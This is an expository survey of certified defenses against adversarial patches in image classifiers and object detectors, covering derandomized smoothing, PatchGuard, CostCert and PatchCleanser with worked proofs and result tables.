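# Certified defenses against adversarial patches and camouflage in object detection

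## What a patch certificate promises

An adversarial patch is a confined area of an image whose content an attacker has chosen to make an image-recognition system give a wrong answer. It is often a printed pattern in the scene, such as a sticker on a road sign or a panel on the side of a vehicle. Most proposed defenses are empirical, meaning that their designers ran the attacks they knew of and counted how many still worked. A certified defense comes with a proof, called a certificate, for a given image or a given object in it. The certificate establishes that no pattern inside a region of stated size can cause a stated failure.

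The first certificates against patches appeared in 2020 and covered only image classifiers. Certificates for object detectors, which pick out vehicles and people in images from cars, surveillance cameras and drones, followed a year later. Detectors are harder to certify, and they are the relevant case for hiding an object such as a truck.

### Boxes, labels and scores

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, whereas an image classifier outputs one label for the whole picture. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) represents each box as six entries: four coordinates, a class label such as "truck", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The operator sets a confidence threshold, and the detector drops every box below it. Lowering the threshold yields more real objects but also more false detections.

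A detector's predicted box usually counts as correct if it has the right label and its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is above 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a truck is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 4,000 pixels and the union is 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the box counts as correct. If the detector instead outputs a box of 200 by 100 pixels that contains the whole true box, the IoU is 0.25 and the box counts as an error.

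Work on certified detectors often uses a more forgiving measure, intersection over area (IoA), which divides the overlap by the area of the true box alone. The shifted box scores 0.80 and the oversized one scores 1. IoA measures how much of the truck the predicted box covers and ignores how far the box extends beyond the truck, which suits a defender who mainly fears missing the truck altogether.

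Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The table shows how both change for a picture with four trucks and five predicted boxes as the threshold drops, letting in one box at a time.

| Confidence of the newest box | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
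| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.55 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision (AP) condenses the whole table into one number. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the threshold varies. Here the detector finds the first two trucks at precision 1 and the third at 0.75, and it never finds the fourth, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69.

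### The patch, and the set of attacks

Early research on fooling image classifiers mostly studied changes that were spread over every pixel and too faint for a person to notice. Such changes are hard to make outdoors, because a camera may not register them and nobody can repaint the background. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, did not try to hide the change. They pasted a patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the average probability of one target label, "toaster". Because the average covered many backgrounds, the patch worked in scenes the attacker had never seen. In their demonstration, a standard classifier labelled a photograph of a tabletop "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence.

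Brown and colleagues explained this by the classifier's need to choose one label. They argued that training teaches it to respond to the most salient item in view, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They expected an object detector, which can report many labels, to report a toaster where the patch was and still detect the other objects normally. But in 2020 *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues, cited patches that made objects invisible to a detector, and other researchers were already trying to protect detectors from a patch in the corner of the image. An attack that makes a detector miss a real object is called a hiding attack. One that makes it report an object that is not there is called a false-target attack or, in some papers, an appearing attack.

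A proof needs an exact statement of what the attacker may do. This is the threat model, and for patches it takes the form of a set. Let x be the original image, and let r be a map of the same size with 1 at every pixel inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Let z be an image that the attacker picks freely, and let ⊙ stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. In the notation of Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*, lightly adapted, the images an attacker can produce are

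A(x) = { (1 − r) ⊙ x + r ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z any image with pixel values from 0 to 1 }

Outside the patch, the attacked image is identical to the original. Inside it, the attacker can choose any pixel values, including noise, a picture of a toaster, flat grey or a continuation of the road. The formula does not limit brightness, contrast, plausibility or the method that produced the pattern, so a proof over A(x) also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. *ObjectSeeker* calls its own certificates over-conservative for physical attacks, because A(x) includes pixel values that a real printer under real light cannot produce.

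R, the list of regions that the attacker may use, contains all the restrictions on the number of patches, their size and shape, and where they may go. For one 5×5 square anywhere in a 32×32 image, R has 28 × 28 = 784 members; for one 42×42 square in a 224×224 image, it has 33,489. A certificate against a square also holds for any shape that fits inside the square, because the attacker can leave some of the square's pixels unchanged. A larger patch, or a second one, falls outside A(x), so the proof does not cover it.

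For detectors, the distance between the patch and the object also matters. The *ObjectSeeker* experiments use three categories. Over-patches overlap the object's box, far-patches are separated from it by more than a tenth of the image's height and width, and close-patches fall in between.

### Why defenders wanted proofs

The case for certificates rests on the poor performance of defenses without them. Chiang and colleagues began with two published defenses that clean up the image before it reaches the classifier. Neighbouring pixels tend to differ sharply inside a patch, so Local Gradient Smoothing dims each pixel in proportion to the local contrast. Digital Watermarking blanks dense clusters of pixels that have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's error.

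Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking both did well against a standard attack aimed at the bare classifier. The attack used a 42×42 patch, covering about 2% of the image, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The classifier labelled 78% of attacked pictures correctly with smoothing and 56% with watermarking. Chiang and colleagues then let the attacker optimize against the defense too. They computed gradients through the smoothing step. The watermarking step has no usable gradient, so they treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing gradients. Accuracy fell to 14% with smoothing and 13% with watermarking, and a 60×60 patch reduced it to 3% and 5%. These attackers were weak because they could place the patch only in the corners of the image.

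An adaptive attacker knows the defense in full and designs the attack around it. Defenses in this field have long shown good results at first and then failed against such attackers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses against adversarial examples that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defense hardly counts as research any more, and attack papers have broken eight, nine, ten or thirteen at a time. Attacks are also becoming automated. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, AI agents together broke 37% of a set of real published defenses. Newer models have since surpassed the ones those agents used, so the figure is better read as a lower bound.

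Defenses for object detectors have had similar trouble. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of empirical defenses against adaptive attacks. Local Gradient Smoothing failed again, this time against a patch optimized partly for smoothness. PAD, a defense built around a large segmentation model, held up fairly well, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of optimizing a patch through such a complex model. That difficulty is real, but a better optimization method might overcome it.

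A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly under the worst attack in A(x). Nobody can compute that worst case directly for a realistic network. Testing attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an untried attack may reduce it further. A certificate gives a lower bound that holds for every attack in A(x).

### The first patch certificate

Chiang and colleagues obtained such a bound by adapting interval bound propagation. The method fixes one position for the patch, so every pixel outside it has a known value and every pixel inside it can be anything from 0 to 1. It then computes the resulting ranges through the network, layer by layer. If a neuron computes 2a − b, where a is an untouched pixel with value 0.6 and b lies in the patch, its output must fall between 0.2 and 1.2. For a layer with weight matrix W, the method multiplies the midpoints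 of the input ranges by W and their half-widths by the absolute values of W's entries. The usual activation functions never decrease, so the method only needs to apply them to the two ends of each range.

At the last layer, each label has a range of possible scores. If the lowest possible score of the true label is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other label, no content at that position can change the answer. The certificate requires this condition to hold at every position in R.

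The ranges always contain the true values, but they are wide because the arithmetic allows every neuron to reach its extreme at once, even where no single patch could cause this. A failed check therefore does not show that an attack exists. Because the ranges are so wide, an ordinary network passes the check for hardly any image, so Chiang and colleagues had to train networks to pass it, using the worst-case margins as the training objective. They tested these networks on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes). All figures are percentages of images labelled correctly.

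| Images and patch | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, attacked | Certified network, no attack | Certified network, attacked | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2×2 | 98.4 | 80.1 | 98.5 | 93.9 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 5×5 | 98.5 | 3.3 | 92.9 | 66.1 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 | 66.3 | 25.4 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 5×5 | 66.5 | 0.4 | 33.9 | 29.1 | 24.9 |

The robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns, which are within about four points of each other, so the bound is fairly tight once a network has trained for it. The column for unattacked images shows that this training lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the larger patch, which covers about 2.5% of the image, clean accuracy halves to a third, compared with a tenth for random guessing.

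The method also scaled poorly with image size, because the number of patch positions grows with the square of the image's width and each position needs a separate pass through the network. Even for 32×32 images, training a larger network on all positions would have taken about 15 days. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained on a few random positions per image, but still checked every position when issuing certificates. The larger network reached 30.3% certified accuracy against the 5×5 patch, with 47.8% clean accuracy. They judged the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The certified defenses that reached ImageNet, from derandomized smoothing onward, dropped interval arithmetic and restricted how much of the image each part of the computation could use.

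### Right answers, alarms and percentages

There are two kinds of certificate. Certified recovery guarantees that the defended system gives the same correct answer for every image in A(x). Certified attack detection is weaker, guaranteeing that the system either gives the correct answer or raises an alert for every image in A(x). *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes the attacker's goal as finding an image that is misclassified without raising an alert.

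The weaker guarantee is much easier to obtain. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) certified 67.1% of ImageNet images in this sense against patches covering 2% of the image, when a recovery defense it cites managed 26.0%. The value of an alert depends on how the system responds to it. *CrossCert* (2024) mentions discarding the image as one fallback, which may be acceptable for a photo archive but may not be in a moving vehicle. An attacker who cannot fool the system can still trigger alerts at will.

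A certificate of either kind applies to one image, while published results are percentages over a test set. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images that a classifier labels correctly and with a certificate. The label must be correct because a classifier that answers "truck" to everything is immune to every patch. For detectors, the corresponding figure is certified recall, the share of real objects that the detector provably finds under any attack in the threat model. The evaluator decides what counts as finding an object. The main *ObjectSeeker* results require only an IoA above zero, so a box with the right label counts if it overlaps any part of the object.

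Checking a certificate this way takes knowledge that nobody has during deployment, because the evaluator needs the true label or box and has to specify R. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), a defense for classifiers that assign several labels at once, defines one procedure for making predictions and another used only for evaluation. *ObjectSeeker*, by Xiang and colleagues, does the same. If a user's images resemble the test set, about the stated share of them will therefore be safe, but the user cannot tell which ones. If the images do not resemble the test set, the share is also in doubt.

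The evaluator certifies a clean image and thereby covers all its patched versions, but a deployed system may receive a patched version and never see the clean one. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved that the existing defenses that work by masking (blanking parts of the image) cannot certify a patched image without its true label if the patch changes the undefended classifier's answer. The masked copy that hides the patch brings back the old answer, which disagrees with the answer for the patched image, so the check fails. The defense may still recover the right label, but it cannot certify it. Zhou and colleagues added further rounds of masking to certify patched inputs as well, and reached 35.1% on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels wide. They assume that every input is either clean or carries a single patch.

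Whether a certified defense helps against military camouflage depends mostly on R. A printed panel on the side of a truck may fit inside a region that a defender can practically certify, but stripes over the whole vehicle let the attacker control every pixel of it. For each defense, we therefore need to know how far its regions can grow toward the size of real camouflage before the certified share falls to zero. We also need to know how much the defense lowers accuracy and adds computing time when no patch is in view, as is often the case.

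## Derandomized smoothing and PatchGuard: voting over small parts of an image

Derandomized smoothing and PatchGuard make many separate predictions, each from a small part of the image, and combine them as votes. A patch can change only the votes from parts it overlaps, and the size of the patch and the size and spacing of the parts limit how many votes that is. The proof therefore requires only the votes on the clean image, without interval arithmetic or other analysis of the network's inner workings.

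### Bands and blocks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, blank all of an image except one full-height vertical band, s pixels wide. They pass the result to an ordinary network, the base classifier, trained on images blanked in the same way. They repeat this with a band starting at every column. A band that runs off the right edge continues at the left, so an image w pixels wide has w bands. The label predicted for each band counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes is the final prediction. A variant keeps an s×s block instead of a band, which gives one vote for every pixel position.

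The word "derandomized" distinguishes the method from an earlier defense by the same pair, which kept only randomly chosen pixels. On MNIST it kept 45 of the 784 pixels, and there are about 4 × 10^73 ways to choose them. The defense could only sample from these choices, so its certificates held with high probability rather than certainty. Column smoothing has few enough bands to try them all, so its certificates are exact. It runs the network 32 times on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 times for random sampling. Counting every band instead of sampling bands at random also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4% to 57.4%.

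Keeping the retained pixels together also makes them more likely to miss the patch. In an 8×8 image with a 3×3 patch, four pixels chosen independently include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time, but a 2×2 block overlaps the patch 25% of the time.

### Counting the corrupted votes

Suppose the patch is m pixels wide and its leftmost column is i. A band that starts at column x covers columns x to x + s − 1, so it overlaps the patch if x is between i − s + 1 and i + m − 1, inclusive. That gives m + s − 1 starting positions. For every other band, the base classifier receives the same input as before the attack, so its vote cannot change.

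In the worst case, all m + s − 1 overlapping bands had voted for the leading label and the patch switches every one of them to the same rival. The leader loses m + s − 1 votes and the rival gains as many, so the gap shrinks by twice that number. Write n_c for the votes for the leading label c on the clean image, and n_c′ for the votes for a rival c′. No patch of width m can change the answer if

n_c > n_c′ + 2(m + s − 1) for every rival c′

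In a CIFAR-10 image 32 pixels wide, with bands of 4 pixels, a 5×5 patch can corrupt 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 of the 32 votes, and the lead must exceed 16. If 25 bands vote "truck" and 7 vote "ship", the lead is 18, and the worst attack leaves truck ahead by 17 to 15. At 24 to 8 the lead is exactly 16, and an attack might force a tie. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the label that comes earlier in the list, so they can still certify the image if the leading label comes before its rival. At 23 to 9 the check fails, but a successful attack may still be impossible because some of the eight bands may already have voted for the rival.

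The patch size enters only in the final comparison, so a single count of votes is enough to check certification for every patch size. The comparison also limits how large a patch can be certified against, because even a unanimous vote leads by only w. With 32 votes and 4-pixel bands, the limit is a patch 12 pixels wide, or 13 if ties favour the leader. For thin bands, it is a little under half the width of the image, however good the base classifier is.

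The formula does not depend on the patch's height, so a certificate against a 5×5 square also covers a strip 5 pixels wide running from the top of the image to the bottom. However, a long, low panel on the side of a truck corrupts as many votes as a square of the same width. With horizontal bands, height would matter instead of width, but on MNIST they certified 45% of images, compared with 53% for vertical bands. The count also assumes a single confined region. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that real disturbances, such as artifacts in medical images, may be irregular or scattered over several places.

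For blocks, the same reasoning applies along both axes, so a patch corrupts (m + s − 1)² votes. With 12×12 blocks and a 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, that is 256 of 1,024 votes, or a quarter, as with 4-pixel bands. The two shapes also keep a similar number of pixels (144 and 128). Levine and Feizi nevertheless certified more images with bands, though the difference on CIFAR-10 was small.

Against the 5×5 patch on CIFAR-10, derandomized smoothing reached 57.6% certified accuracy with 83.8% clean accuracy. That was nearly twice the certified accuracy of interval bound propagation, and training took 2.5 GPU-hours instead of 15.4. On MNIST, interval bound propagation did better, with about 60% certified accuracy against 52%. Many bands of an MNIST image are entirely black, and a classifier that must choose one digit for such a band votes arbitrarily. Levine and Feizi therefore let the base classifier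 vote for every label whose score passes a threshold, or for none. This raised the best certified accuracy with bands on MNIST from 22% to 53% but made little difference on CIFAR-10, where every band contains some image content.

The ImageNet experiments used bands 25 pixels wide in images 299 pixels wide. A 42×42 patch can corrupt 66 of the 299 votes, so the top class must lead by more than 132 votes for the prediction to be certified. Clean accuracy was 44.6%. Certified accuracy was 13.9%, about the same as Local Gradient Smoothing's accuracy under an adaptive attack.

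### Vision transformers as the base classifier

The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so any network that classifies narrow bands more accurately can replace it. In *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) replaced the usual convolutional network, ResNet, with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels layer by layer, and when only a band remains, most of its computation goes to blank space. A vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Each token can draw on all the others in every layer, so the network can combine information from the top and bottom of a band from the first layer.

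The transformer can also save time by skipping tokens that are completely blank. A 224×224-pixel image cut into 16×16-pixel squares has 196 tokens, and a band 19 pixels wide touches only 28 or 42 of them. Each token carries a code for its position, so dropping the blank ones loses no information, and doing so hardly changed accuracy.

The table shows results on ImageNet, in per cent except for the last column. ViT-S is a small vision transformer, about the size of ResNet-50, and ViT-B is a larger one. Bands are 19 pixels wide unless otherwise noted.

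| Base classifier | Clean, undefended | Clean, smoothed | Certified, 1% patch | Certified, 2% patch | Certified, 3% patch | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 51.5 | 22.8 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 79.9 | 63.5 | 36.8 | 31.6 | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 81.8 | 69.3 | 43.8 | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B, 37-pixel bands | 81.8 | 73.2 | 43.0 | 38.2 | 34.1 | 58.7 |
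| ViT-B, every tenth band | 81.8 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 31.4 | 3.2 |

Swapping ResNet-50 for ViT-S raises certified accuracy against the 2% patch by 13 points, but part of that gain comes from the band width, because 19-pixel bands suit the transformer better than they suit ResNet-50. When Salman and colleagues trained and certified ResNet-50 with 37-pixel bands, it reached 27%, about 6 points below the transformer. A fairer estimate of the architecture's contribution is therefore about 6 points, plus the gain in speed and clean accuracy.

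Wider bands at test time improve clean accuracy because each vote uses more of the image. They also let the patch affect more votes. The two effects on certified accuracy roughly cancel on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 certified accuracy falls steeply once the bands are wider than 4 pixels.

The last row of the table uses only every tenth band, which cuts the number of votes that a 32-pixel patch can corrupt from 50 to 5. For a 23-pixel patch, the number falls from 41 to 5 (4.1 rounded up), so the certified accuracy is the same for the 1% and 2% patches. This version takes about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50 and a little over three times as long as an undefended ViT-B. Salman and colleagues also tried blocks on ImageNet, where each image has 50,176 of them. Even after they searched over block sizes and spacings, certified accuracy was up to 5 percentage points lower than with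 bands.

### Small receptive fields

Derandomized smoothing compares only vote totals and ignores where the votes come from. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy example in their *PatchGuard* paper. Eleven parts of an image vote in the order C C W C C W C C W C C, where C is correct and W is wrong, and a patch can corrupt any three votes in a row. The correct label leads by 8 to 3. Corrupting three votes could reduce a lead by as much as six, so derandomized smoothing cannot certify the image. But any three neighbouring votes include a wrong one, so the patch can flip at most two correct votes, and the correct label still wins by at least 6 to 5. PatchGuard uses the positions of the votes in this way, and it gets all the votes from a single run of the network.

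A convolutional network computes a grid of feature cells, each holding numbers computed from one region of the image, called its receptive field. The network normally averages the cells and then applies a final layer that turns the average into a score for each label. Applying that layer to each cell first and averaging afterwards gives the same result, but it also gives each cell its own scores, which can be used as votes.

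The cells of an ordinary network are poorly suited to this kind of voting because their receptive fields overlap almost completely. In ResNet-50, each field measures 483×483 pixels, which is larger than the 224×224 image. When Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a patch covering 3% of the image, the share of cells favouring a wrong label rose from 60% to 84%, and the network misclassified 99.9% of images. The patch also produced extremely high scores in the cells it influenced, and a few such scores can outweigh all the others in an average.

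PatchGuard therefore uses BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 originally designed to make classifications easier to interpret. BagNet replaces many of the 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Two filters in a row, each three pixels wide, cover five neighbouring pixels, but they cover only three if one of them is a single pixel wide. Over the whole network, this greatly shrinks the receptive field, to 17×17 pixels in the version that Xiang and colleagues mostly used. Neighbouring receptive fields start 8 pixels apart (the stride), so a 224×224-pixel image has a grid of 26×26 cells.

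The number of cells that a patch can corrupt follows as it did for bands. Let the patch be 32 pixels wide and start at column i. A receptive field overlaps it if the field starts between column i − 16 and column i + 31, a range of 48 columns. Fields start every 8 columns, so the range contains 6 of them. For patch width p, receptive field r and stride s, the number along each axis is

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

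where the brackets mean rounding up. The patch therefore corrupts at most a 6×6 window, or 36 of the 676 cells. That is 5% of the votes, compared with 22% for 19-pixel bands, mainly because a band extends over the full height of the image.

### Robust masking and its proof

Averaging would still let 36 corrupted cells determine the result, because nothing limits the size of their scores. PatchGuard prevents this with robust masking. For each label, it sets negative scores on the grid to zero, removes the 6×6 window with the highest total, and adds up the remaining scores. It then chooses the label with the highest sum.

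To see why this works, take a wrong label such as "bus" and fix the position of the patch. Let t be the total evidence for "bus" in the cells that the patch cannot reach. The attacker cannot change t. Let e be the evidence that the attacker creates in the 6×6 window within reach. The defense removes the window with the highest total, e′, and since the attacker's window is one of the candidates, e′ is at least e. The final score for "bus" is then

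t + e − e′ ≤ t

The inequality holds whether the removed window coincides with the attacker's, partly overlaps it or lies elsewhere. If the attacked cells have high scores, the defense removes them or another window whose total score is at least as high. Low scores in those cells do not help the attacker. In either case, a wrong label is left with no more evidence than it had outside the patch.

The most an attacker can do to the true label is reduce its scores inside the window to zero, because the defense discards negative values. The defense has no access to the true label, so it also removes the highest-scoring remaining window from that label's map. The score left after both removals is the lowest the true label can have.

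Suppose the evidence for "truck" adds up to 1,000 on the clean image and the evidence for "bus" adds up to 300. At one position, the patch could wipe out cells holding 200 of the truck evidence and 20 of the bus evidence, and the remaining window with the most truck evidence holds 150. The truck score is then at least 1,000 − 200 − 150 = 650, and the bus score is at most 280, so no patch there can succeed. PatchGuard certifies the image if the correct label's minimum score exceeds every wrong label's maximum score at each of the 441 possible window positions. The check only sums scores over one grid and needs no further runs of the network.

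A gentler version removes a window only if it holds more than a share T of the label's evidence. The attacker can then stay just below the threshold and keep e, which raises the limit for a wrong label from t to t/(1 − T). On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a threshold of 0.8 improved clean accuracy from 95.0% to 95.5% but cut certified accuracy from 86.7% to 6.2%. Xiang and colleagues therefore set T to zero, so the defense always removes a window, even when the image has no patch. This does little harm because the evidence is spread over many cells. For nearly 93% of ImageNette images, the network still gave the right label whichever 6×6 window they removed.

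### Results and the cost in clean accuracy

Xiang and colleagues compared five defenses, and the table shows the three that certified the most images. The last column is for robust masking applied to the votes from Levine and Feizi's bands instead of those from BagNet's cells. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Images | Patch, share of image | Derandomized smoothing | PatchGuard with BagNet | PatchGuard with bands |
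|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 1% | 92.1 / 82.3 | 95.2 / 89.0 | 92.3 / 83.1 |
| ImageNette | 2% | 92.1 / 79.1 | 95.0 / 86.7 | 92.1 / 79.9 |
| ImageNette | 3% | 92.1 / 75.7 | 94.8 / 83.0 | 92.1 / 76.8 |
| ImageNet | 1% | 44.4 / 17.7 | 55.1 / 32.3 | 44.1 / 19.7 |
| ImageNet | 2% | 44.4 / 14.0 | 54.6 / 26.0 | 43.6 / 15.7 |
| ImageNet | 3% | 44.4 / 11.2 | 54.1 / 19.7 | 43.0 / 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 83.9 / 68.9 | 84.5 / 63.8 | 84.7 / 69.2 |
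| CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 83.9 / 56.2 | 83.9 / 47.3 | 84.6 / 57.7 |

The two columns for bands show the effect of robust masking alone, which is only one or two points. Most of PatchGuard's lead on ImageNet comes from BagNet and from how Xiang and colleagues trained it. During training they hid the window with the most evidence for the true label, so the network learned to use evidence from more of the image. Without this step, certified accuracy against the 2% patch on ImageNet was 13.3% instead of 26.0%. BagNet is also much faster than bands. PatchGuard with BagNet took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 388 for derandomized smoothing with ResNet-50 and 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50.

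PatchGuard lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 labels 76.1% of images correctly and an undefended BagNet only 56.5%. Robust masking takes off another one or two points, so nearly all the loss comes from the small receptive fields. A cell that covers 17×17 pixels can detect fur or a piece of wheel, but not how the parts of an object fit together. This matters less with ten classes, and on ImageNette accuracy falls from 99.6% to 95.9%. DetectorGuard, which later placed a classifier of this kind inside an object detector, had the same limitation.

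Widening the receptive field recovers some clean accuracy but exposes more cells to the patch. On CIFAR-10, with an 8×8 patch covering 6% of the image, a 33-pixel field gave 87.9% clean and 20.6% certified accuracy, and a 9-pixel field gave 75.0% and 37.5%. (BagNet received these images enlarged to 192×192.)

PatchGuard also requires the defender to choose the window size in advance. Salman and colleagues call its guarantees brittle because a model set up for one patch size certifies nothing against a larger patch. The defender can choose a larger window to be safe, which reduced certified accuracy only slightly on ImageNette. With a window large enough for a 4.5% patch, PatchGuard certified 86.0% of images against a 1% patch, compared with 89.0% when the window was sized for the 1% patch. The defender must still set a maximum patch size in advance, whereas counting band votes certifies each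 image against patches up to whatever size the winning class's lead allows.

A patch's shape matters less than its area if the defender knows the shape. Xiang and colleagues tried rectangles from 16×144 to 144×16 pixels, each covering 4–5% of the image, and certified 11.7–15.3% of ImageNet images. A long panel on a vehicle is therefore no harder to certify against than a square of equal area, if the window matches the panel's proportions.

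### Top-k certificates and larger patches

Some systems return several candidate labels, as a shopping app does when it looks up a photographed product. A top-k certificate guarantees that the true label stays among the first k, which is easier to guarantee than first place. Against the 2% patch on ImageNet, PatchGuard certified 52.9% of images for the top five labels, twice the percentage it certified for the top label alone.

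In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such certificates were much weaker than necessary. PatchGuard compares the true label with one rival at a time, checks whether that rival could overtake it with all the corrupted votes, and counts the rivals that could. But each corrupted vote can go to only one label, so the rivals cannot all receive the full number at once. With 1,000 classes, the comparisons in effect count up to 999 times as many votes as the patch can corrupt.

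In their example, 9 of 17 votes go to "panda", 4 to "dog" and 4 to "cat", and the patch can corrupt 3. If it covers three panda votes, the untouched votes stand at 6, 4 and 4. Panda must stay in the top two, because dog and cat would each need two more votes to draw level with it and the attacker has only three. PatchGuard's analysis still allows for panda falling to third place, because dog might reach 7 with all three extra votes, and so might cat.

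Their method, CostCert, generalizes this. For each patch position, it discards the votes the patch could corrupt and calculates how many more votes each rival label would need to tie with the true label. It then adds up the k smallest of these shortfalls, counting zero for rivals already tied or ahead. If, at every position, the sum exceeds the number of corruptible votes, the true label stays in the top k. This avoids enumerating every way to distribute those votes, and checking the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took about 17 minutes.

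Zhou and colleagues compared CostCert with PatchGuard's masking, using bands of 19 pixels and the same vision transformer for both. For the top five labels on ImageNet, CostCert certified 69.6% of images against a 1% patch, 66.4% against a 2% patch and 64.0% against a 3% patch, while PatchGuard certified 66.5%, 62.2% and 58.3%. CostCert's advantage grows with the patch because PatchGuard's comparison counts each additional corrupted vote once for every rival label. With a single label, there is only one place to defend, so CostCert has no advantage. PatchGuard certified 43.5% of images against the 2% patch and CostCert 41.0%, although PatchGuard's clean accuracy was about a point lower. Defenses that mask the patch itself, such as PatchCleanser, have since outperformed voting on single labels, but their proofs do not extend to the top k labels.

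The difference is clearest for a patch 96 pixels wide, which covers about 18% of the image and can corrupt 96 + 19 − 1 = 114 of the 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues found 2,365 ImageNet images for which all 224 bands voted correctly, yet PatchGuard could guarantee only that the true label would be in the top 1,000, and ImageNet has only 1,000 classes. Taken alone, each of the 999 other labels could receive all 114 corrupted votes and beat the true label, which keeps 110. But two of them would need 220 votes to both reach 110, so at most one can, and CostCert guarantees that the true label places second or better. Across three datasets, and for the top five or top ten labels, CostCert certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images at this patch size, while PatchGuard certified none.

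Changing how the votes are counted cannot restore a guarantee for the top label here, because an attacker who controls 114 of 224 votes has a majority. This limit comes from using bands and does not apply to every form of voting. A 96-pixel patch reaches 14×14 of BagNet's cells, or 29% of them, and Xiang and colleagues certified the top label for 50.7% of ImageNette images at that patch size. ImageNette is much easier than ImageNet because it has only ten classes. Xiang and colleagues also point out that a patch this large can cover the entire object, leaving a classifier almost nothing to recognize.

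## PatchCleanser and its successors: masking the patch twice

Voting defenses lose accuracy because each vote comes from a small part of the image. A masking defense instead blanks the patch and gives the rest of the image to an ordinary classifier. Since the defender does not know where the patch is, it can blank every possible location in turn. At least one of the resulting copies will have no patch, but the attacker can still influence the labels of the others, which may outnumber the patch-free ones. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a second round of masks to pick out the right copy. It works with any image classifier, and the share of ImageNet images it certifies against a 2% patch is higher than PatchGuard's accuracy without an attack.

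### Covering every position

A mask the size of the patch, moved one pixel at a time, would eventually hide the patch. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, that takes 193 × 193 = 37,249 masks, each needing its own run of the network. Larger masks can stand further apart. Along one axis, let n be the width of the image, p the width of the largest patch the defender expects, and k the number of mask positions the defender can afford. The distance between neighbouring masks (the stride s) and the width of each mask (m) are then

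s = ⌈(n − p + 1) / k⌉

m = p + s − 1

The first mask starts at column 0, the next at column s, and so on, and the last one sits flush with the right edge. A mask that starts at column i hides the whole patch if the patch starts anywhere from column i to column i + m − p, a run of exactly s columns. The next mask hides a patch that starts at column i + s, just after that run, so together the masks cover all n − p + 1 columns at which the patch can start.

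For a square image n = 224 pixels wide, a square patch p = 32 pixels wide and k = 6 mask positions per axis, the patch has 193 possible starting columns. The stride is therefore 193/6 rounded up, or 33, and the masks are 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. They start at columns 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160. The first hides any patch that starts in columns 0 to 32, the second covers starts in columns 33 to 65, and the last covers starts in columns 160 to 192. Using the same six positions vertically gives 36 square masks, at least one of which hides the entire patch wherever it is. Each mask has four times the area of the patch and hides about 8% of the image.

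Choosing k involves a tradeoff between time and accuracy. Two positions per axis give only four masks, but each must be 128 pixels wide and hides almost a third of the picture.

### The two rounds

In the first round, the classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If the labels all match, the defense returns that label. Otherwise, it checks each mask that produced a label other than the most common one. It leaves that mask in place, adds each of the 36 masks in turn, and labels the resulting copies. If these labels all match, the defense returns that label. If not, it moves on to the next mask. If no mask passes this check, it returns the most common label from the first round.

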